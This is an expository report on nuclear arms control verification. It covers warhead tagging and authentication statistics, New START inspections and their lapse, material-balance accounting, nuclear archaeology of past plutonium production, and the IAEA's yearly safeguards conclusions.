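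*Development and Demonstration of a Buddy-Tag Prototype* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) reports further tests of the tag's electronics in noisy surroundings. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, a 2020 journal article, reports a longer series of indoor and outdoor tests with a sensor not subject to export controls.

These trials tested whether a box can detect that someone has moved it. They did not test whether a state could take surplus warheads out of a site after the announcement. DeLand and colleagues said that every tagging scheme needs a way to watch the site's perimeter until the inspectors arrive, but their project did not address how to do this. Watching the perimeter is harder for warheads than for the missiles Sandia first had in mind, because a warhead fits into many more vehicles and buildings. In 2017 they still listed a live exercise, a simulation of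 a whole weapons complex and an analysis of how an adversary might defeat the tag as future work.

The basic design does not deal with mock-ups either. A state could put fake warheads beside the tags and hide the real ones elsewhere, and the numbers would still match. DeLand and colleagues answered that the state would then have to store and maintain the real warheads in secret, and that inspectors could measure a random sample of the declared warheads.

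### Telling real warheads from fakes

Such measurements use radiation, and a real warhead may fail the test or a fake may pass it. In *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence*, Kütt, Philippe and colleagues (2014) worked out how many times to repeat an imperfect test before declaring an item real or fake.

In the main example, a real warhead passes a single test 95 per cent of the time and a fake passes 5 per cent of the time. If inspectors tested 100 real warheads once each, they would expect five to fail, and the chance of at least one false accusation would be more than 99 per cent. The host therefore wants a rule that rejects no more than one real warhead in 1,000, while the inspectors want one that accepts no more than one fake in 100.

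The solution is to keep testing each item until it has either three passes or four failures, which takes at most six tests. A fake is then accepted about 0.2 per cent of the time and a real warhead is wrongly rejected about 0.01 per cent of the time, so both error rates are somewhat lower than the two sides required. Few extra tests are needed because most real warheads pass their first three. In one simulated inspection, clearing 100 real warheads took 313 tests. In another, inspectors found all three fakes in the batch using 312 tests.

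The number of tests inspectors need depends on how well the fakes imitate real warheads. If a fake passes 5 per cent of single tests, they need an average of 3.2 tests for each real warhead. The average rises to 8.4 if it passes 30 per cent and 17.9 if it passes 50 per cent. Kütt and colleagues considered pass rates of up to 20 or 30 per cent acceptable, but a cheating host will try to build fakes that pass more often.

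Their calculation assumes that errors are independent from one test to the next, and they left systematic errors for later research. A fake whose radiation matches that of a real warhead in every respect the instrument measures will pass every test, just as the inert material in the Oak Ridge exercise passed every weighing.

Any such test also must not reveal the warhead's design. Kütt and colleagues built on a method that compares each item with a *template*, a warhead known to be genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at a deployment site. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each radiation detector with a starting count. A real warhead brings the total to a number that both sides agreed beforehand, so inspectors learn from the result only that the item matches the template.

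To pass off a fake, a host would need to load the fake's detector differently from the template's. But the inspectors decide which detector goes with which item, so they have an even chance of exposing the fake in a single comparison. For a large batch, they can add the template to the batch and check that all the items match.

### New START in operation

New START, which ran from February 2011 to February 2026, used much simpler methods. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of these weapons. Between exchanges, they notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving its base for repair. By early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications.

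Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifying number. Together with the notifications, these numbers let the other side follow a missile from the factory to its base and then to its destruction. An inspector who read a number that was missing from the data would have found an undeclared missile. The numbers resembled Fetter and Garwin's tags but gave weaker protection, because the owner applied them and could have painted the same number on two missiles.

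Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten could be "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were at sites with only non-deployed weapons. At a missile base, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried, then chose one missile to check. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, as long as inspectors could still count them. If the host said an object on the missile was not nuclear, inspectors could check it for neutrons.

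Inspectors did not have to confirm that the objects they counted were real warheads. The treaty capped deployed weapons, so a state would cheat by mounting more warheads than it listed, and a fake on a missile would only use up part of the state's allowance. The kind of authentication that Kütt and colleagues studied becomes necessary when a state gets credit for a warhead, for example by presenting it for dismantlement.

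The value of ten counts a year depends on how widely a state cheats. Suppose it has 300 missiles and 30 carry more warheads than declared. If each inspection picks a missile at random, ten inspections have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 30. If only three missiles are overloaded, the chance is 10 per cent in a year and about 60 per cent over nine years.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* gives a rate of 18 visits a year before the pandemic, and the total of 328 inspections by March 2020 shows that each country was using its whole quota. The two sides had also dealt with each other's questions in a joint commission. Neither side could know which missile the other would choose, so nine years of clean counts were good evidence that the lists were accurate.

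### From inspection to estimate, 2020 to 2026

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission. Russia suspended its participation that February but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. Within months the two countries stopped exchanging data and notifications. Gunsauls (2023), in *Mighty Ninety, DTRA conduct mock New START inspection*, reported that American teams were still rehearsing inspections that July, at a missile base in Wyoming, in case Russian inspectors returned.

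The reports now had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, which can be used to count silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Russia's last declared total, for September 2022, was 1,549, one below the limit, so even a slight increase could have taken it over. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the official assessment was that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. In its last report before the treaty expired, the State Department estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the caps, CBS News reported in February 2026.

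American officials were thus still fairly sure, four to six years after the last inspection, that there had been no large build-up. Adding several hundred warheads would have meant work at many bases, and intelligence agencies would probably have noticed some of it. The inspections had also let officials confirm that the count on a particular missile matched the list on a particular day. Without fresh lists, they no longer had a declaration to check, so they had doubts about the total as well as its accuracy.

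New START expired on 5 February 2026, as the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) confirmed. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the central limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists found no sign of a formal reply before the deadline. When the treaty expired, the US government called for a "modernized" treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

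No binding limits had replaced New START by November (Averre, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026). Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for fewer nuclear weapons (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit*, 2026). The latest step is a plan for the three countries to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). A new agreement would have to start with fresh declarations, and China has never made one of this kind.

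### Weapons outside the declared sites

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of the strongest US-Russian verification systems, including New START, and found no known major failure. These systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation, but a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. The record probably misses little for long-range missiles and bombers, because satellites can see silos, submarines and airfields whether or not a state declares them.

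New START provided much less information about warheads. It did not count those in storage or on shorter-range weapons, and inspectors had no right to search for them. A state could have added warheads to storage while keeping every New START list accurate.

Tags would extend the count to stored warheads, but Fetter and Garwin accepted that they "could not discover hidden stockpiles of undeclared weapons". They argued that tags would instead make such stockpiles expensive. A state could not send an untagged missile to a declared factory, test range or repair depot, so it would need secret versions of all three, and any accident might expose the programme. They added that a hidden force would have to be a sizeable fraction of the legal one to matter militarily.

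Both points apply better to the mobile missiles of the 1980s than to warheads under deep reductions. A warhead needs maintenance, but it is much smaller than a missile and does not need test flights of its own. And if each side has 100 weapons, 20 hidden ones are equal to a fifth of the legal force, compared with little more than 1 per cent under a limit of 1,550.

To look beyond the declared sites, inspectors need the right to visit places where a state says it has no weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024) listed visits to declared facilities and inspections of suspect sites as possible verification activities. Swiss soldiers and international researchers rehearsed such a visit on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence base near Menzingen in Switzerland. The Open Nuclear Network's *Menzingen Verification Experiment. Summary* (2023) describes a model inspection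 to confirm that a storage site held no nuclear weapons, under rules drafted by UNIDIR. According to UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), the Swiss armed forces provided the site and Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, provided equipment.

The base had no warheads, so the exercise could show whether hosts and inspectors could follow the procedure, but not how often inspectors would find a hidden weapon. Even a perfect inspection of this kind can rule out hidden weapons at only one site on one day.

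## Measurement: material balances and the reconstruction of past production

The plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a hidden warhead had to be made in a reactor or an enrichment plant. If inspectors can work out how much of this material a state's plants produced and compare it with what the state can account for, they may find that some is missing, even if they don't know where it is. At working plants, they check the accounts at regular intervals. For production that ended before they arrived, they look for the physical traces it left.

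### The material balance

Inspectors of a reactor can mostly rely on counting fuel assemblies, each with a known content, a method that *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) describes as item accountancy. Counting does not work at a plant that dissolves fuel or turns uranium into gas or powder. Staff there have to weigh and analyse material in bulk, and every measurement has some error. For each period, the inspectors draw up a material balance:

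material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. According to its records, it should hold 105 kg. If the stocktaking finds 102 kg, the material unaccounted for is 3 kg. The missing 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes or lost in waste, someone may have taken it, or it may never have existed because a scale read slightly high when the material arrived. The figure can also be negative, if the stocktaking finds more than the records show.

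To establish a closing stock at Los Alamos in the United States, Wendelberger explains, staff lock the accounts so that nobody can enter a transaction during the count. They check that each item outside the main vault is present and its seal intact, and re-measure a random sample of the items that have no seal. Staff do this every two months in the main processing areas.

To judge a gap of 3 kg, inspectors need its *standard error*, the typical size of the gap that measurement errors alone would produce. If they set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors, a plant with no missing material has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A loss equal to the threshold would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the gap as to enlarge it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be twice the threshold, or 3.29 standard errors.

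Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes inspectors miss more diversions. Cobb, Sapir and colleagues (1978) set the threshold at three standard errors in *Concepts for Inventory Verification in Critical Facilities*, which gives about one false alarm in 1,000 tests. The smallest loss with a 95 per cent chance of detection then rises from 3.29 to about 4.6 standard errors. Inspectors can lower both the false alarm rate and the smallest detectable loss only by measuring better.

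### How errors grow over successive periods

Random errors partly cancel from month to month, so their total over n months grows only with the square root of n. Systematic errors do not cancel, so their total is n times the monthly error. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two totals.

Suppose that a plant measures what enters and leaves each month with a random error of 2 kg and a systematic error of 1 kg. Errors in stocktaking matter less over time, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock and the mistake cancels. In the first month the combined error is √(4 + 1) = 2.24 kg. A loss of 3.29 times this, or about 7 kg, would have a 95 per cent chance of detection, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The table continues the calculation with the same probabilities.

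| Months in the balance | Random error | Systematic error | Combined error | Detectable loss | Detectable loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 kg | 1 kg | 2.2 kg | 7 kg | 7.4 kg |
| 4 | 4.0 kg | 4 kg | 5.7 kg | 19 kg | 4.7 kg |
| 12 | 6.9 kg | 12 kg | 13.9 kg | 46 kg | 3.8 kg |
| 24 | 9.8 kg | 24 kg | 25.9 kg | 85 kg | 3.6 kg |

If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, in a single month, that month's balance has a 97 per cent chance of detecting the loss, but if they spread the theft over a year, the annual balance has a 14 per cent chance.

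The last column falls towards 3.3 kg but never below it, because of the systematic error. With only random errors it would fall towards zero, and inspectors could eventually detect even the smallest leak. In the same way, a concealment method that inspectors cannot recognise kept the probability of cheating from falling below a certain level. In the annual balance, halving the random error would reduce the detectable loss from 46 kg to 41 kg, while halving the systematic error would reduce it to 30 kg. Inspectors therefore gain more by recalibrating the scales against an independent standard than by weighing everything twice on the same scales.

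### Tests on a running total

Monthly balances are better for detecting a sudden theft, and annual balances for detecting a gradual one, so inspectors may want both. But every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With twelve monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a plant where nothing has been stolen has up to a 46 per cent chance of at least one alarm in the year. To hold the annual chance to 5 per cent, the inspectors in the example would have to raise the monthly threshold from 3.7 kg to 5.9 kg, which would reduce their chance of detecting an 8 kg theft in the month it happened from 97 to 83 per cent.

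Page's test, named after the statistician Ewan Page, is a compromise. Inspectors keep a running score, adding each month's gap and subtracting a fixed allowance, here 2 kg. If the score falls below zero, they reset it to zero. They raise the alarm when it passes a limit, here 6 kg. With these errors, an honest plant would trigger the alarm in roughly one year out of 20. If four months show gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 4 kg, the score goes 1, 3, 6, 8 and triggers the alarm in the fourth month, although no single gap reached the monthly threshold of 5.9 kg.

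If someone takes 3 kg a month and the systematic error is zero, Page's test raises the alarm after about six months on average, whereas the monthly test takes about a year. If the systematic error hides 1 kg of the loss each month, the apparent loss is 2 kg and Page's test takes almost a year and a half. A running total therefore detects the loss sooner, but it is no less vulnerable to a constant bias.

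Plant operators traditionally stop the process and clean out the equipment to take stock, which is practical only once or twice a year. In *near-real-time accounting*, they estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant runs, and close a balance every few days or weeks. This provides more frequent data for sequential tests such as Page's. Because less material passes through the plant in each shorter period, the errors on a single balance are also smaller.

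Repeated checks detect missing material much better when the loss is concentrated in a few places than when it is spread thinly. Cobb and colleagues modelled a research reactor with 1,200 to 1,600 kg of plutonium in some 2,000 metal drawers, where a full stocktaking would take weeks and expose staff to radiation. They simulated inspectors who instead measured a random tenth of the drawers every two months. If 8 kg was missing as whole plates or drawers, the chance of detecting the loss was 61 per cent after one sample, 93 per cent after three and more than 99 per cent after five. If a thief shaved a little off a very large number of plates, the sampling could detect the loss only when it reached about 20 kg.

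They judged such shaving very unlikely, but proposed a second method that would catch it. The operator would return the reactor to a standard arrangement and measure how readily it sustained a chain reaction, which depends on the total fuel present. They calculated that this would reveal a loss of less than 1 kg. An operator could cheat by misstating the arrangement, but the random samples would probably reveal this.

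### The dispute over large reprocessing plants

Reprocessing plants are the hardest case because so much plutonium passes through them in liquid form. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, put the usual gap between recorded and measured plutonium at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput. Spent fuel from a power reactor is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes a year separates about 800 kg, with an annual gap of 4 to 8 kg. A commercial plant can be ten times larger. Cochran concluded that a state with such a plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless an informant revealed it.

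His own percentages give a slightly longer time. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would have an annual gap of 40 to 80 kg, or one significant quantity every five to ten weeks. But the annual balance may be less sensitive than he suggested. If 0.5 to 1 per cent is the standard error, a loss would have to reach 130 to 260 kg, or 16 to 33 significant quantities, before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting it from the balance.

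Near-real-time accounting solves part of this problem. The plant separates about 150 kg a week, so with an error of 1 per cent a weekly balance could detect a loss of about 5 kg, not counting the error in estimating what is in the tanks. This would probably expose a state that took 8 kg in one week, but no balance would show a loss of 150 grams a week, which would add up to about 8 kg in a year.

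The usual reply to this criticism is that accounting is only one layer of safeguards. Inspectors also use cameras, seals and radiation monitors, and at a large plant they can be present whenever it operates. These measures can detect the removal itself, but detecting a slow diversion then depends mostly on them. Cochran also argued that the significant quantity is too large by a factor of about eight. If he is right, inspectors would have to find losses of 1 kg, which even the weekly balance could not detect.

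A material balance covers only material entered in the accounts. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller on an enrichment plant whose operator understates its capacity, waits for the inspectors to leave after their monthly visit, and runs undeclared uranium through the machines. The declared accounts still balance because they include neither the undeclared feed nor its product.

### Plutonium production recorded in graphite

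A balance also needs a first opening stock, and in a country that made plutonium for decades before inspections began, that figure depends on old records. *Nuclear archaeology* reconstructs past production from physical evidence. The Federation of American Scientists called for research on it in 1991, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States ran a programme from 1992 to 1998. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes the programme's main product, the graphite isotope ratio method.

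Many plutonium production reactors use graphite blocks to slow the neutrons. Operators replace the fuel many times, but most of the graphite stays for the life of the reactor. It contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium, whose isotopes absorb neutrons at different rates. Boron-10, for example, disappears much faster than boron-11, so the ratio between them at any spot in the graphite shows how many neutrons have passed through it. Neutrons also turned uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium, so analysts can use a computer model of the reactor to convert each ratio into local plutonium production. They then extrapolate from the sampled spots to the whole core.

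The main field test took place at Trawsfynydd, a Welsh power station that was starting to decommission its reactors. Between 1995 and 1997, the team took 90 graphite samples from one of them. The operator provided the design and the operating history but withheld its plutonium records until the estimate was complete. Relying mostly on titanium measurements, the team estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium over its life, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. The estimate was within 0.3 per cent of the operator's figure.

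That agreement was partly luck. If the standard error really is 5.2 per cent, an estimate has only about a 5 per cent chance of coming this close. One test cannot show whether the method is usually this accurate, but the result gives no reason to doubt the 5.2 per cent figure. The team also had the operating history from a cooperative owner, which inspectors might not get from a state under suspicion.

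Taking more samples and sampling more reactors reduces some of the error. Wood and colleagues calculated that if inspectors sampled all 13 Russian plutonium reactors, each with an independent error of 5 per cent, the error on the total would be about 1.4 per cent (5 divided by the square root of 13). They acknowledged that the errors would not be completely independent, since all 13 estimates would use the same methods. If half of the variance came from a shared source, such as the reactor model, the error on the total would be 3.7 per cent. Some Russian reactors have also had coolant leaks that may have contaminated the graphite, and in many cases workers have replaced the graphite lining of the fuel channels.

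Losses in reprocessing also limit how accurately past production can be reconstructed. Graphite shows how much plutonium the reactor made, but the reprocessing plant recovered only about 95 to 99 per cent of it, depending on the batch. Wood and colleagues considered the resulting error of 1 to 2 per cent extremely difficult to reduce, so they saw little point in making the reactor estimates much more accurate than that.

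The method requires a permanent structure close to the fuel. Heavy-water reactors, which Israel, India and Pakistan have used for their weapons programmes, have no graphite to sample. Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, proposed sampling the aluminium vessel that holds the heavy water instead. They supported the idea with simulations of a Canadian reactor that India copied, and called for a full-scale test to establish its accuracy.

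### How much the answer depends on records

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (2004) notes that the method works without detailed operating records, though they can reduce its uncertainty. Jung and Göttsche (2022) measured the effect of such records in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method* and found that the most influential was *burnup*, the energy that operators extracted from each kilogram of fuel before removing it. Lower burnup produces plutonium with a higher proportion of plutonium-239, the isotope that weapons designers want.

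Computer simulations of the small graphite reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea started from one hypothetical boron measurement and varied whatever inspectors might not know. The measurement was consistent with 57 to 62 kg of plutonium if inspectors had a good estimate of the burnup, and 51 to 62 kg if they had a poor one. For a large heavy-water reactor, the ranges were roughly 8.9 to 10.2 tonnes with a good estimate and 8.4 to 10.3 tonnes with a poor one. The percentage error hardly depended on how much plutonium the reactor had made, so the error in kilograms grew with the total.

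Jung and Göttsche suggest that inspectors first identify the unknown that causes most of the uncertainty, then look for evidence on it. At Yongbyon, more graphite samples would not reduce the uncertainty about burnup, so fuel records or other independent evidence of burnup would be more useful.

### Evidence in waste

Reprocessing waste can provide independent evidence of past production because it contains isotopes whose proportions depend on the fuel's burnup and the time since it left the reactor. The waste may also outlast the plant that produced it. The IAEA used waste samples to test North Korea's first declaration in 1992. Such samples are harder to interpret if operators poured the waste of several campaigns into one tank.

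*Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) uses Bayesian inference to separate the mixture. The method starts with a range of plausible values for each campaign, taken for example from the state's records, and calculates which values best explain the measured isotope ratios. On synthetic data it could separate two campaigns, but it sometimes failed when the burnup was low, as it is in the production of weapons plutonium.

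Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, adapted the method to Yongbyon, with isotope ratios chosen for low burnup. They simulated a tank with waste from five reactor cores, assumed a 5 per cent error on each ratio, and analysed the sample three times:

| Starting information about burnup | Result |
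|---|---|
| Narrow ranges from current outside estimates, which include the true values | Little new information for most cores |
| Wide ranges | Clear peaks at the true value for all five cores |
| Ranges that are too high and exclude the true values | Results crowd against the lower limit, which points towards the truth |

The third row is the useful one for verification. If the ranges came from a false declaration, the waste would not fit them, and inspectors would see in which direction the declaration was wrong.

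Nobody outside North Korea is sure whether it unloaded a full core of fuel from the reactor before 1994, which would bring the total to six cores instead of five. Jung and colleagues simulated the waste from both histories and compared how well a five-core and a six-core model predicted its isotope ratios. In each case, the model that matched the simulated history predicted them better.

They took the uninformative result in the first row as strong evidence that the sample agreed with the starting information. That is reasonable for burnup, since the other two analyses showed that the ratios respond to it, but not for dates. In all three analyses, the method gave flat results for the time since each core left the reactor, so it could not have revealed a false date. Both the evidence and the tool for interpreting it came from simulation, so an error in the reactor physics could also have gone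 unnoticed. Jung and colleagues say the next step is to test the method on real reactors with known histories. *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology* (Rademacher and Göttsche, 2024) returns to Trawsfynydd with a Bayesian analysis of several isotope ratios at once, to recover details such as the reactor's power and operating periods.

Figueroa and Göttsche (2019), in *Nuclear archaeology*, argued that the field lacked a systematic way of combining records with measurements. Comparing the two can reveal faults in either. A state that falsified its logbooks would have to make them consistent with the graphite, the waste and the fuel deliveries at the same time, and the reactor's operation affects each of these differently.

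### Uranium

Evidence for past uranium enrichment is weaker. An enrichment plant leaves behind *tails*, the uranium from which it has removed much of the uranium-235. Their composition shows roughly how much enriched product the plant made, but tails can be hard to trace and measure after decades of storage. Uncertainty about the tails was a central problem in South Africa's uranium balance in the early 1990s.

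*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) proposes a different way to reconstruct past enrichment, by measuring the radiation dose absorbed by PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon. Alpha particles from uranium damage the plastic, which changes the heat a sample releases when it recrystallises. In the laboratory, the researchers could detect the dose expected inside enrichment equipment after the production of enough material for one weapon, and could tell weapons-grade from reactor-grade production. The paper cites an uncertainty of ±120 tonnes in the world's past production of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 5,000 weapons.

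### What a few per cent means in weapons

A moderately sophisticated weapon may need only about 4 kg of plutonium, half a significant quantity. The table converts the errors at both rates.

| Plutonium | Uncertainty | Weapons at 8 kg | Weapons at 4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon in simulation, burnup poorly known | Range of 11 kg | 1 | 3 |
| Trawsfynydd reactor, 3.63 tonnes | Standard error of 5.2%, or 190 kg | 24 | 47 |
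| United States, all plutonium | 2.4 tonnes less than the books show | 300 | 600 |
| Russia, 125 tonnes, all 13 reactors sampled | Standard error of 2.4%, or 3 tonnes | 380 | 760 |

The Russian row combines the 1.4 per cent for the reactors with 2 per cent for reprocessing losses. Without sampling, the uncertainty is far greater. In 1995 the Russian physicist Anatoli Diakov published estimates of 125 and 150 tonnes within weeks of each other, and later settled on the lower one. Wood and colleagues equated a difference of 25 tonnes with about 3,500 warheads. NSI's *China's Historical Plutonium Production* raised an earlier estimate for China from 3,450 to 5,200 kg by changing the assumptions about when production fell and stopped.

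For a small programme, the method is precise enough to be useful. Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, assumes that North Korea has roughly 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of highly enriched uranium. With errors of 10 and 20 per cent respectively, the uncertainty is about seven warheads. But if the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to a few hundred warheads each, the uncertainty about their plutonium could be as large as the arsenals.

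The American gap of 2.4 tonnes shows which errors remain even when a government examines its own records. According to Göttsche, more than two thirds of it arose before the late 1960s, when measurements and reactor calculations were poorer, and it is unclear whether the missing plutonium ever existed. Nobody can remeasure a batch processed in 1950. British officials found that many early records had been destroyed and that some surviving figures had no units of mass.

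Waste is different because much of it still exists, so further measurement can reduce the error in estimates of how much plutonium it contains. In 1996 the US government estimated that 3.4 tonnes of plutonium had gone into waste. Later assessments put the figure at 12.7 tonnes, of which 3.7 tonnes was material the government had already known about but classified differently. Inspectors have a reason to insist on further measurement, because a state that wanted to keep 100 kg of plutonium could report its production honestly and claim that the 100 kg had gone into waste or nuclear tests.

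Claims about tests would be especially hard to check. The United States, Russia and Kazakhstan spent 17 years securing the material left at the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Around the time they finished, in 2012, a Kazakh team found plutonium in five new areas, some of which held enough for a weapon.

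## The IAEA's yearly conclusions about states

Material balances, seals and production histories each test one part of a declaration. Once a year the IAEA combines these kinds of evidence into a judgement on every state under safeguards and publishes the results in its Safeguards Statement. The strongest judgement, called the *broader conclusion*, is that all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities.

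### How the agency evaluates a state

The IAEA assigns a *state evaluation group*, a team of its own specialists, to every state with a safeguards agreement. The group collects the state's accounts, inspectors' findings, environmental samples, satellite images, scientific papers, export reports from other countries and information that governments pass on. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, took nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. That averages about 15 images for each of 191 states.

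The group looks mainly for contradictions. Suppose a state declares that a plant enriches uranium to no more than 5 per cent. If inspectors wipe a surface there and a laboratory finds particles enriched to 20 per cent, either the declaration is wrong or the particles came from elsewhere, perhaps on second-hand equipment. The group would also question a paper on reprocessing by local engineers if the state had declared no such research. The agency then asks the state to explain, and may ask for a visit.

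According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the overwhelming majority of the information the agency uses comes from states themselves and from its own safeguards work. This is a weakness when the agency judges whether a state's declaration is complete, because evidence of a secret plant is more likely to come from images, foreign trade records, tips or stray particles in a sample.

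Satellite images also show less than a visit would. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) describes signs that a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon in North Korea, a site analysts already knew to watch, was in use. The agency added that without access it could not confirm what was happening inside.

### From the first inspections to the broader conclusion

Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors first check a state's initial report and then visit declared sites year after year. If these visits go well, the agency concludes that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. The agency also looks for signs of undeclared material, but it does not offer credible assurance that none exists until the state has an Additional Protocol.

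Once a protocol is in force, the state sends its wider declarations and the evaluation group compares them with all its other information. Before drawing the broader conclusion, the agency must have evaluated all the relevant information about the state, made any complementary access visits it needed, and addressed every anomaly and inconsistency. It can then do so if it has found nothing that, "in its judgement", would raise a proliferation concern. The agency repeats the evaluation every year, so a state can lose the conclusion.

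A state with the broader conclusion usually moves to *integrated safeguards*, under which inspectors visit its declared sites less often. For example, if the agency is confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can check the country's spent fuel less often. But if the agency is wrong about the plant, the mistake is more serious under this arrangement, because inspectors would also be slower to notice missing fuel.

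The agency drew its first broader conclusion in 1999, two years after its Board approved the model protocol. Recent cases have taken much longer. Morocco first received the conclusion for 2024, although its protocol had been in force since 2011. The United Arab Emirates has had a protocol in force since 2010. Rasheed (2026), in *UAE secures IAEA's highest nuclear safeguards assurance for fourth year*, counts 2025 as the country's fourth year with the conclusion, so its first was 2022. South Africa did not receive the conclusion until 2010, almost two decades after its first declaration.

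Such delays are often administrative, so a long wait is weak evidence that a state is hiding something. In 2019, 23 states with protocols submitted no protocol declarations, and 16 of them had never submitted their first. About a tenth of all states caused problems over inspectors' visas, and about a fifth restricted or delayed the approval of individual inspectors. A quarter of the states with an active protocol for small quantities had nobody who reliably answered the agency's questions.

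### What the agency concluded for 2024 and 2025

For 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, and its conclusions differed greatly in scope:

| Group of states | Number | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
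| Comprehensive agreement without a protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Old protocol for small quantities | 15 | None |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected sites remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

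The first four rows add up to the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, about 41 per cent of which had the broader conclusion. Of the 137 that also had an Additional Protocol, all but one are in the first two rows. The exception still had the old protocol for small quantities.

For 2025, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 whose evaluations were continuing. The figures for 2018 were 70 and 59. The number of states still being evaluated grew because new protocols entered into force.

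Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency drew conclusions for 189 states for 2023. The number fell to 175 for 2024, after the agency stopped drawing conclusions for the 15 states with the old small quantities protocol. It had previously reported that declared material in these states remained in peaceful use, even though they did not have to declare their material. Those earlier conclusions had almost no evidence behind them, though they were not false.

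### States that lost the conclusion

One state that had previously received the broader conclusion did not receive it for 2019. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA policy official, identified it as Libya in notes on a copy of the agency's report. The report lists Libya among the states with the narrower conclusion, and Libya must have received the broader one earlier because it was under integrated safeguards in 2014, which require it. War is the most likely reason for the change, since fighting reached the outskirts of Tripoli in 2019 and the agency wrote that poor security in certain states could interfere with planned field work.

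Ukraine had the broader conclusion for 2019 but has since lost it. According to the European Union, the agency withheld it again for 2025 because inspectors could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material, for reasons outside the country's control. The agency found nothing in Ukraine that raised a proliferation concern. For Iran, it could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about declared material at several facilities. The IAEA (2026) had warned Tehran of this outcome in January.

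The agency withdrew its broader conclusion for Ukraine because it could no longer verify it, not because it had found a violation. An old broader conclusion is therefore a poor guide to a state's current situation, especially since inspectors visit less often while the conclusion is in place.

### Mapping the routes to a bomb

From the late 1980s, rules called the Safeguards Criteria determined how often inspectors visited each type of plant and how much they checked. The rules set detection probabilities of 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) or 90 per cent (high), depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. The 90 per cent level applied to material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation.

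These rules treated each plant separately, so a research reactor got much the same inspections whether or not the country had a laboratory that could extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel. The rules also listed activities but not the objectives behind them, and the IAEA acknowledged that its staff had come to concentrate on completing the list.

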